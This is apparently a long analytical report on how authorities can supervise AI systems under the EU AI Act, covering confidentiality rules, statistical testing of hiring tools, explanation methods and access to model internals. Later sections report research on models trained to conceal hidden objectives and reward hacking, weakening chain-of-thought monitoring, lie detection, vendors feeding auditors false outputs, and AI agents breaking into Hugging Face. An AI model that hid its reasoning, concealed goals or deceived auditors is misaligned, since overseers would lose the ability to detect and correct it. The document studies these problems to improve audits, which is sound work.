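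If a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of a system, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises. The supervisor can see it immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only the supervisor's staff with the right security clearance may read it. This rule doesn't apply to a private company that sells face recognition to the police. The company keeps its own documentation and must supply it in the usual way.

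An authority that receives confidential information about these systems from another authority must consult that authority and the agency using the system before disclosing it, if disclosure would jeopardise public or national security. Authorities may not exchange sensitive operational data, which the Act defines as data about police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings.

In return, the Act requires a more independent supervisor, either the data protection authority or an equivalent body. The European Data Protection Board recommended choosing national data protection authorities, according to gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024). It also suggested considering them for other Annex III systems likely to affect people's rights over their data. The Board was recommending its own members, but they have long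 experience of questioning police forces about databases.

The security argument is strong for some information. If smugglers learn that a border system flags tickets bought with cash less than two days before departure, they will buy earlier and pay by card. A suspect who learns which photographs a face recognition system searches may realise that the police are looking for him. Criminals seem to have much less to gain from knowing that a system exists, what it is for, or how often it is wrong about people of different origins. The Act nevertheless hides a system's existence and purpose from the public along with the more sensitive details, and does not require an agency to publish those error rates.

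Critics object that scrutiny is weakest where the state has most power over people. EDRi and its co-signatories think that having to go through market surveillance authorities will especially hinder bodies that monitor policing and migration. The objection seems right about outsiders, since journalists and lawyers can look up a hiring tool but not an asylum tool, even though a rejected asylum seeker may face deportation while a rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere. It is less convincing about the official supervisor, which has an express right to see an agency's file immediately. Oversight then depends heavily on whether that authority has enough staff with both security clearance and technical skill, because few others can notice what it misses.

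Some systems aren't subject even to this supervision. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. AI components put into service before 2 August 2027 in the EU's large border and asylum databases have until the end of 2030 to comply.

Suppose an asylum agency builds software that estimates from a recording whether a person speaks the dialect of the region she says she comes from. A human rights institution hears that the software often fails for people from border regions, where dialects mix. It can't find the system in the register, so it writes to the data protection authority, which supervises the agency. Article 77 entitles the institution to documentation that it needs. But under Article 78, only data protection authority staff with security clearance may read the agency's file or any copy of it. Read literally, Article 78 bars the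 institution from seeing documentation that Article 77 entitles it to, and the Act doesn't explain how to reconcile them.

IHREC suggested that supervisors provide detailed summaries or redacted material from the restricted parts of the database, and they could do the same for the file. For example, a supervisor could provide a table of error rates by region, which is not a copy of the documentation and would reveal nothing about any investigation. The institution could also ask for a test under Article 77(3). The condition for a test, that the file is insufficient, should be easy to meet if the institution may not read the file. The supervisor could then run recordings from volunteers of known origin through the software, while the institution helps choose the speakers and sees the results.

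## What testing from outside can show

Black-box access means being able only to submit inputs to a system and see its outputs. The inspector in the hiring example relied on it when she submitted 200 pairs of CVs and found the penalty for career gaps. Even if a firm disputes how much help it owes her, with an ordinary account and enough time she can measure how often the tool makes mistakes, whether its results differ between groups, and how much changing one detail alters a score.

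### Errors, gaps and single changes

An inspector can count errors only when she knows the right answer, and with real applicants she rarely does. She can instead write CVs for which the answer is clear. For example, if a vacancy requires a forklift licence, she can submit 400 CVs that mention one in different wordings, and count how often the tool's explanation wrongly lists the licence as missing. Twenty mistakes would be an error rate of 5%. This measures how accurately the tool extracts facts from CVs, which is much easier to test than how well it assesses applicants.

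The tests by Buscemi and colleagues include one for calibration, or whether a system's confidence matches its actual performance. For a hiring tool, this would mean checking whether people with high scores turn out to be better employees. Employers have that information only for the people they hired, most of whom the tool scored highly.

To compare groups, the inspector needs results for many real applicants and must know which group each belongs to. She can test one detail using only pairs of CVs like the 200 she submitted, but a tool can treat men's and women's names alike and still put women at a disadvantage, as the equality body's case showed.

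### How much a sample can establish

Suppose the inspector obtains results for 500 men and 500 women who applied through the tool. It recommended 150 of the men (30%) and 120 of the women (24%) for interview, a gap of 6 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70/500 + 0.24 × 0.76/500) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The earlier formula for the fifty employers showed how often chance would produce such a gap under equal treatment. This one estimates the size of the gap. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 6 points, from about 0.5 to 11.5. So the tool probably recommends men more often, but the true gap could be trivial or almost twice the measured one.

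If the inspector can choose her sample size in advance, she will want a good chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Statisticians often aim for 80%, which they call 80% power. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of applicants she needs in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% power. With only 500 in each group, she would detect a true gap of 6 points about 57% of the time, and she would need far larger samples to detect smaller gaps.

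| True selection rates | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 24% | About 855 |
| 30% and 27% | About 3,550 |
| 30% and 29% | About 32,600 |

Pairs of CVs are more efficient because both versions have the same qualifications. Suppose she submits 500 CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and the tool again recommends 30% of the men and 24% of the women. Suppose also that it recommends only the man in 40 pairs, only the woman in 10, and treats both alike in the rest. The standard error is then √(40 + 10 − 30²/500)/500, or 1.4 points, and the interval narrows to between 3.3 and 8.7 points.

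She also has to account for how many comparisons she makes. If she checks 20 independent characteristics of a perfectly fair tool, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look suspicious. She should repeat any surprising result on fresh data, or require stronger evidence from each comparison.

A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester submits 3,000 CVs and the tool never crashes or returns a meaningless score. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so she can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 0.1%. A firm that scores two million applicants a year could still have up to 2,000 failures annually. The calculation also assumes that the CVs are independent and drawn at random from the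 kind the tool receives, so 3,000 variations on one template would establish much less.

### From a gap to discrimination

Even a precise figure would not settle whether the tool discriminates, because EU law sets no single number above which a gap is unlawful. The *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* (2018), by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the Council of Europe, says in its section *Role of statistics and other data* that courts do not appear to have set a strict threshold. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) adds that judges decide case by case whom to compare. The inspector could find one gap among all applicants and a different one among only those who meet the minimum requirements for the job.

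US guidelines suggest, as a rule of thumb, that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Kaya and Bogers (2026) warn in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that this rule may not apply in the EU. It would not help much here either, because the sample is too small to show whether the tool meets it. The women's rate of 24% is exactly 80% of the men's 30%, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 65% to 98%.

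In the *Seymour-Smith* case, the EU Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. According to Thompsons' *European Court of Justice Decision in Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet the requirement. The Court thought that, on the face of it, the women's percentage was not considerably smaller. The gap was 8.5 points, larger than the 6 points in the hiring example, but the women's rate was 89% of the men's. The firm in that example would therefore prefer to measure the gap in points, while an equality body would prefer to use the ratio.

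According to its press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice (1999) left national courts to assess whether the statistics were valid, how large the disparity was and how long it had lasted. In a separate ruling, excerpted by Lexploria, it required statistics to cover enough individuals. An inspector with two years of consistent results from many employers would thus have a better case than one with a large gap from a single month.

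The firm might answer that the gap reflects the applicants. If 30% of the men and 24% of the women were suitable, a tool that made no mistakes would produce the same figures. Equalising the selection rates would then mean choosing some unsuitable people or rejecting some suitable ones. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, points out that some measures of fairness are mathematically incompatible, which lets companies pick the one that makes them look best. A European standard on managing bias might narrow the choice, but DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) was still a draft in November 2026.

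Before the 2026 amendment, Meding also observed that the Act's rules on bias mainly concern the data that go into a system. Its rules on biased outputs cover only systems that keep learning after sale, so ordinary discrimination law governs most outcomes. An inspector who finds a gap would probably do best to cite the risk management duties in Article 9. If she found it with an ordinary account, the firm would have trouble defending a risk assessment that overlooked it.

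### What auditors have found

Researchers have run many such tests on language models. Most wrote their own instructions for general-purpose models, so their results are more useful for learning how to test than for judging the hiring products on sale.

A test of one model is a poor guide to its successor. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to advance invented applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). Every later model either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. Among OpenAI's later models, the gap was first 0.61 points in favour of Black names and then indistinguishable from zero.

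The result also depends on which output the auditor examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymised résumés into twelve versions each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read them, each in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The lists of recommended jobs showed only a slight tilt towards management for men. By contrast, most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews. These findings are compatible, because a model may favour women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them.

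But Keita and colleagues had also changed the descriptions, using words like "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When they used the same descriptions for both sexes in 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An inspector who changes several details at once can't tell which of them caused the difference.

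Two studies of mortgage lending reached different results. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications, each in two versions. The applicant's finances stayed the same, but the neighbourhood was mostly White in one version and had a large minority population in the other. Three of the models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost equal decisions but gave different reasons for the two versions, which a comparison of approval rates would have missed. When it rejected both versions of a New York application, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" in 51.3% of cases for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% for White ones.

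*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Tripathy and Buckmann at the Bank of England (2026), found no racial gap in decisions on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Their main model was Google's Gemma-3. It is hard to tell whether the difference from Agarwal and colleagues' result comes from the models, from using names instead of neighbourhoods, or from the information supplied. Tripathy and Buckmann included credit scores, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had none and acknowledge that this may have led the models to give the neighbourhood more weight.

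### What more queries cannot cure

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for sampling the wrong people. If the inspector writes all her CVs in fluent Portuguese with Portuguese diplomas, even ten thousand of them will not reveal that the tool misreads Brazilian CVs. *P2NIA* (2025), which proposes a privacy-preserving way to audit models, reports experiments in which the black-box estimate of the gap between groups settled on a wrong value as the sample grew. Choosing queries to save money can also bias the sample. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) warns that a method that picks the most informative cases may concentrate on a narrow range of inputs.

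When testing a hiring model, the job advertisements matter as much as the CVs. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in advertisements led models to favour non-White candidates, while wording about cultural fit did the opposite. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An inspector should therefore test with real advertisements from employers and the firm's own instructions to the model.

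Another problem is not knowing who belongs to which group. Kaya and Bogers inferred sex from first names where people had not stated it, which works well in Denmark. Nobody can infer a disability from a first name. Wrong guesses also make real gaps look smaller. If the inspector mislabels 10% of the people in each of two equally large groups, a true gap of 6 points will appear as 4.8. A bigger sample would make her estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

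Test results also go out of date. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies the case where the owner changes the model after an auditor has seen a sample of its outputs. Even a small change can alter the result. Tripathy and Buckmann used another language model to rewrite the instructions to their apparently fair mortgage model, and the new instructions produced significant bias against applicants with Black-associated names. Results can also shift without any change to the software. At Jobindex, the Danish recruitment company that Kaya and Bogers studied, the share of women among the top recommendations rose slightly over 27 months although the company never retrained the model. The researchers suspect that the mix of people in its CV database had changed.

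The test also covers only the score, while applicants are affected by what a recruiter does with it. For each vacancy, Jobindex gives its recruiters a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies and compared the chances of women and men in the database, with 1 meaning equal chances.

| Candidates | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
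| Top of the AI's list | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.85 |

An inspector who tested only the recommendations would have overestimated the disadvantage to women. The study doesn't prove that the list made recruiters fairer, because they chose when to use it and may have used it more for some kinds of jobs than others. One of the two researchers also works for Jobindex. Elsewhere, recruiters might increase the disadvantage, so the inspector has to look at the employer's decisions as well as the tool's output.

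### Comparing tests with real use

An AI system can behave differently under inspection than in use, either because its provider arranges this or because the model responds to signs that it is being tested.

More queries do not necessarily expose a developer who gives an auditor false answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They used about a thousand small models to train detectors for this, then tested the detectors on other models. A detector that saw only the models' final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. These models were far simpler than a hiring tool, but the problem is general, because a false "no" looks the same as a true one.

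Inspectors therefore compare their tests with logs from real use, when the provider had no reason to expect a test. In the hiring example, the inspector could take 1,000 applications that employers have kept, together with the scores the tool gave at the time, and resubmit them through her own account. Language models sometimes answer identical requests differently, so she should submit each application twice to see how much the scores vary between identical requests. If her own two scores differ by more than two points in 3% of cases, but her first score differs from the logged one by that much in 20%, the tool she is testing doesn't behave like the one that employers used.

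A difference in the scores may have an innocent explanation, such as an update in the meantime, which the version numbers in the logs should show. If the versions match, the firm needs to explain the difference. The comparison works best with logs that employers hold themselves. It is much weaker if everyone has deleted the CVs, because she can then compare only the overall pattern of scores, which might have changed because the applicants were different.

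### When outcomes answer the legal question

An authority can answer many legal questions without knowing why a system produces its results. Indirect discrimination, for example, doesn't depend on intent, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains. An employer could hardly justify a disadvantage to women by arguing that nobody understands the model. And if a provider promises 90% accuracy on a task in the instructions for use and a sound test finds 70%, the reason for the shortfall doesn't affect whether the promise was true.

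The experiments by Goyal and colleagues support this view for group gaps. More queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points when the detector was capable enough, while access to the models' internal workings reduced it by only 1 to 3. The researchers think this is because a gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

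Tripathy and Buckmann argue that testing outputs is not enough. They found that their mortgage model still held information about race that could change its decisions if someone manipulated it. This is a good reason to worry about tampering and about the next update. It is a weaker objection to a finding about past decisions, since the tool did not discriminate against applicants it treated equally, whatever it might have done under other instructions.

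Outcome testing is least useful for rare cases. If one applicant in 500 uses a sign language interpreter, a random sample of 3,000 will include about six such people. Six successes show only that the failure rate for that group is probably below 39%. The inspector can write extra CVs only for groups she has thought of. Even large audits can have few cases for some groups. Two of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group that Agarwal and colleagues compared contained only 44 and 57 pairs.

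New situations are even harder to test, because no sample of past applicants contains them. A university may introduce an unfamiliar type of degree, or applicants may discover that hidden text in a CV raises their scores. An authority might accept that risk for a hiring tool and rely on monitoring to catch the problem later. Relying on monitoring is much worse for AI in a medical device, where the first failure could kill someone. To show by testing alone that such a device fails less than once in 100,000 uses, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and would have to start again after any change that might affect the result.

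## What explanations and access to a model's internals add

Outside tests reveal little about rare cases and new situations. An inspector who understood how a model turns a CV into a score could predict how it would treat an applicant unlike any she had tested. She might gain that understanding from explanations of individual outputs or from white-box access, the ability to inspect a model's parameters and internal computations as well as its outputs.

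### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

A system can be opaque to an outsider for three reasons. The company may keep it secret. The outsider may lack the expertise to read what the company hands over. Or the system may be so complex that even its developers can't trace an output back to reasons a person could follow.

Legal powers of access address only secrecy. An authority that lacks expertise can train its staff or hire experts. But if nobody can explain how a model works, neither an access order nor hiring will provide an explanation.

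If a hiring tool adds points for experience and subtracts them for years out of work, an inspector who obtains the formula will understand it in minutes, even if the formula was secret. Anyone can download an open language model with 70 billion parameters, but reading them at one per second would take about 2,200 years, and the reader would still not know how the model treats career gaps.

When a company refuses to explain a score on grounds of trade secrecy, outsiders can't always tell whether it is withholding the explanation or doesn't know it. Access to the model at least lets the authority find out which is true.

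### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution methods try to explain an output by giving each input a share of the credit or blame. One of the best-known methods uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

The calculation starts from the average score of all applicants. It then reveals one applicant's details in some order and records how much each detail changes the expected score. Because the order can affect the result, the method averages over all possible orders. With only two inputs, A and B, the credit that A receives is

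½ [*v*(A) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)],

where *v* is the expected score when only the details in brackets are known. The credits of all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants only by postcode, giving 70 points to those from the north of a city and 50 to those from the south. Half the applicants live in each part. Everyone in the south has a migration background and nobody in the north does. The firm has recorded each test applicant's background to check for bias, but the tool doesn't use it. An applicant from the south scores 50, which is 10 below the average of 60. How much of that gap is due to her postcode, and how much to her background?

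The answer depends on the expected score when only her background is known. The interventional method keeps her background fixed and draws a postcode at random from all applicants, as if background and postcode were unrelated. Half the draws come from the north, so the expected score is 60. The conditional method uses only people who have a migration background. They all live in the south, so the expected score is 50.

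| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(nothing) | 60 | 60 |
| *v*(postcode) | 50 | 50 |
| *v* | 60 | 50 |
| *v*(both) | 50 | 50 |
| Credit to postcode | ½(−10) + ½(−10) = −10 | ½(−10) + ½(0) = −5 |
| Credit to background | ½(0) + ½(0) = 0 | ½(−10) + ½(0) = −5 |

An inspector can conclude from the interventional result that changing the background entry alone would not change the score. The result does not show that the tool treats the two groups alike, since their scores are 20 points apart. A firm that wrote "migration background: 0" in its technical documentation would describe its formula accurately but could badly mislead a reader about the formula's effects.

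From the conditional result, she may conclude that background predicts the score. She may not conclude that the tool uses it. Imagine a second tool that ignores postcode and openly takes 20 points off anyone with a migration background. It would give every real applicant the same score as the first tool, so the conditional method would again split the blame equally. The interventional method would put all of it on background. This could matter in court, because an employer can sometimes justify indirect discrimination, but has far less room to justify using ethnic origin itself. (A postcode that separates the groups this perfectly might not count as a neutral criterion anyway.)

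The interventional method also has a weakness, because it has to score people who don't exist, such as a northerner with a migration background. This is harmless for a simple formula, but a complex model trained only on real applicants may give such people meaningless scores.

A provider that includes attributions in its file should therefore state which method it used. An inspector should get attributions from both methods where possible, because a large difference between them suggests that some inputs are proxies for others. Gyevnar and colleagues note that explanation methods in general, not only Shapley values, can give very different results on the same data, and that explanations produced after a decision may misrepresent what caused it. Such explanations can also help a company hide the reasons for a harmful decision. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper,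 Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which an adversary exploited these methods to produce misleading explanations for harmful decisions.

Attribution is harder still for a language model, which reads a whole CV instead of a short list of inputs. A program can delete the line "2019–2021: caring for my children" and measure how the score changes. But the deletion leaves a two-year gap, which may also lower the score. The line's measured effect therefore depends on what the program puts in its place.

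Both Shapley methods can work from inputs and outputs alone. They summarise how a model behaves and can help testers choose what to test next, but they do not show how the model computes a score.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the hiring example, an applicant's career gap might appear in this text even if it isn't in the two sentences shown to the recruiter. A chain of thought is attractive evidence because an inspector can read it without special training.

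But the text may not match what determined the score. Casper and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to reflect how the models reached them. More recent models gave some grounds for optimism. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that current models had trouble shaping their written reasoning on request, which should also make it harder for them to keep something out of it.

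By November the outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning was worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some kinds of later training can make models better at controlling what they do write. The researchers expect written reasoning to become a weaker guide as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) similarly found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

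This research is mainly about catching AI agents that do something dangerous. For an inspector, written reasoning is probably better evidence against a system than for it. If the reasoning about an applicant includes a prediction that she will probably have another child soon, the inspector has an excellent lead, and the firm will find it hard to claim that it had no warning. The inspector learns very little from reasoning that never mentions children.

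She can measure how often the model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed the score. Suppose that in her test of career gaps, the score fell in 180 of the 200 pairs of CVs, but the reasoning mentioned the gap in only 30. Then in at least 150 pairs the reasoning omitted something that changed the score, and the firm can't rely on it to show that gaps don't matter.

She may not get the text. Article 12 does not clearly require the firm to log it, and the company that runs the language model may give its customers only a summary.

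### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues made the best-known case that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them and has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a firm adds a filter to its CV-screening tool that corrects the scores of CVs resembling a well-known bias test, the tool will pass that test while the model behind the filter stays as biased as before. Black-box tests that find a fault also give the developer little idea how to repair it.

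White-box access lets an auditor use several more techniques. The first is to compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each part of the input would change the output. A program can use them to find inputs that make the system fail, instead of searching by trial and error. This works better for images than for text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, but researchers have found ways to adapt the technique to text.

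She can also train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from a model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes an input). Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no probe can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the chatbot treats both groups alike than any number of sample conversations. But a probe that succeeds doesn't prove that a model treats groups differently. The mortgage model that Tripathy and Buckmann studied held information about race even though its decisions showed no racial gap.

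Another technique is to train the model a little further and see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove return. This test matters more for a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon than for a hiring tool.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. The AI Act grants broad access of this kind, at least on paper. It is much less clear about white-box access, because a national authority's right to demand a model's parameters is disputed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying investigations after an incident, treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator. It places a company that uses someone else's model one level higher, with "grey-box" access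 to logs and instructions but not to parameters. The inspector in the hiring example can demand the firm's logs and probably its instructions to the model, so she should have roughly the same access as the firm.

Companies object that their models could leak. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run analyses through an API that never releases the parameters, or work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors visit the plants they check. Companies also dispute the benefit of access. Google claimed, while lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is fairly plausible for source code, which reveals little about a large language model, but it isn't an argument against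 access to the parameters.

Cen and Alur (2024) take a more moderate position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that anyone who wants more access should ask in which contexts the auditor needs it. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks and measure what the system does, though they lose that last advantage if the company lets the auditor test a different version from the one in use.

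### Experiments with different levels of access

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic seemed to show the value of access to a model's internals. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded it during training, and to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API, a contrast that Goyal and colleagues also note.

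Four teams are too few to establish much. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Even if every team with full access succeeded and every other team failed, researchers would need three teams of each kind to bring the probability of getting that result by chance down to 5%. The successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how much access to the parameters contributed. Researchers can't repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

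Sheshadri and colleagues avoided these problems by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to disclose the behaviour. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

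| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many opening words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best results came from black-box tools. White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because they often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

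One case shows how access to internals can be useful. Some of the models criticised AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. By chatting with one of these models, the agent discovered this behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that sorts activations into recognisable topics, the agent saw activity related to AI governance and criticism of government, so it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. But it did better with a tool that writes opening words for the model's answers, succeeding in 15 of 16.

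The result supports Google's position less strongly than it appears to. Some of the black-box tools that did best involve choosing the first words of a model's answer or making it continue raw text. Many commercial services don't allow this, so an inspector would need a special account. Haiku 4.5 is also far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might make better use of internal evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they planted the behaviours, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise by themselves.

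Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the value of internals depends on the question. Access to them added little when measuring gaps between groups, but was decisive for detecting false answers from a developer. They also tested detectors for lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector trained on 3,000 conversations without activations scored 0.90 on average, while one trained on just 100 conversations with one layer of activations scored 0.92. Adding more layers barely improved the score.

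Those results are for the kinds of lies the detectors were trained on. On new kinds of lies, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on average, even with full access and the most data, and for one kind it was close to chance. An inspector could hardly rely on such a detector, because she doesn't know in advance how a model might mislead her.

Internal evidence can also make a weak report look stronger. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model act as an auditor and write reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. With each passage, the auditor received evidence from inside another model that had processed the passage. In a control condition, Yoo replaced this with evidence from a different passage without telling the auditor. The auditor cited the irrelevant evidence almost as often as the real evidence (9.65 versus 10.13 times per report).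 In 39 of the 60 reports with swapped evidence, the conclusions were largely correct but the auditor had seriously misused the evidence. Only three of those reports warned that the evidence might be weak.

Human experts might be more careful than a small language model, but an authority that hires a contractor to analyse a model's internals could use the same check. It could include some results from an unrelated model and see whether the contractor notices.

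For the hiring tool, the most promising use of internals is to suggest new tests. Suppose the firm runs an open language model on its own servers, so the inspector can get access to the parameters. She already knows that a career gap lowers a CV's score by eight points. By comparing the activations for CVs with and without a gap, her experts find a pattern that also appears when a CV mentions military service, a long illness or a degree that took seven years. They don't know whether this pattern affects the score, so they write new pairs of CVs and find that a long illness lowers it by eleven points. The eleven-point drop goes into the decision, and the firm and a court can check it without understanding activations.

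### What companies show outside evaluators

Some AI companies now voluntarily give outsiders access that may be greater than a national inspector's. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

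In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | National authority | AI Office, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
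| Basis for access | The company's consent | The AI Act | The AI Act |
| Who chooses the questions | At OpenAI, both sides agree on the scope | The authority | The AI Office |
| Access to internals | Depends on the agreement | Disputed | Technical access, including source code |
| Publication | By the evaluator, after any redactions | Limited by confidentiality rules | Limited by confidentiality rules |
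| If the company refuses | No legal penalty | Fines and corrective orders | Fines and corrective orders |

An earlier inquiry shows how narrow voluntary access can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR carried out what Goyal and colleagues describe as the only outside investigation. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove from the report anything that wasn't already public. An authority that accepted such terms would give up much of what the Act allows it to demand.

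The newer agreements look better, and evaluators who spend months inside a company may learn things that no inspector would know to ask for. But these evaluators can't make a company correct anything, and they mostly study dangerous behaviour by the most advanced models, so they are unlikely to have looked at career gaps.

The Commission could combine the two approaches by appointing METR's staff as independent experts under Article 92. But an expert whose everyday work depends on a company's consent may hesitate to give the regulator a damaging report about that company.

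### Should high-risk systems use models that people can read?

Providers of high-risk systems could avoid the need to explain opaque models by using interpretable ones, such as a short formula or a list of rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed this in 2019, arguing that explanations of black boxes are often unreliable and that an interpretable model can be just as accurate for many decisions. Gyevnar and colleagues take the more common view that interpretable models are usually less accurate.

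Who is right probably depends on the data. If a decision rests on a few well-defined facts, such as income and missed payments, a complex model may do little better than a simple one. But nobody has a short formula for recognising skin cancer from the pixels of a photograph. CVs are somewhere in between, because they contain dates and qualifications as well as free text.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. A language model finds 40 of them, and a readable formula that selects the same number of people finds 37. With the formula, three fewer suitable people get an interview. In return, an inspector can see exactly how it treats career gaps, and a rejected applicant can check whether the firm got her facts right. Many people would accept that trade-off for a hiring tool. They would be less willing to accept it for a medical device that missed three more patients with cancer.

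The claimed loss of accuracy from using a simple formula also needs checking. A firm that can't find out how rejected applicants would have performed may measure accuracy by how often its tool agrees with recruiters' past decisions. A complex model can copy those decisions more closely, including any prejudice against mothers or foreigners, so part of its measured advantage may come from reproducing that prejudice.

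Interpretable models aren't necessarily fair, as the tool that scored people by postcode shows. But an inspector who read the tool's formula would see the problem at once, without having to choose between two versions of the Shapley value.

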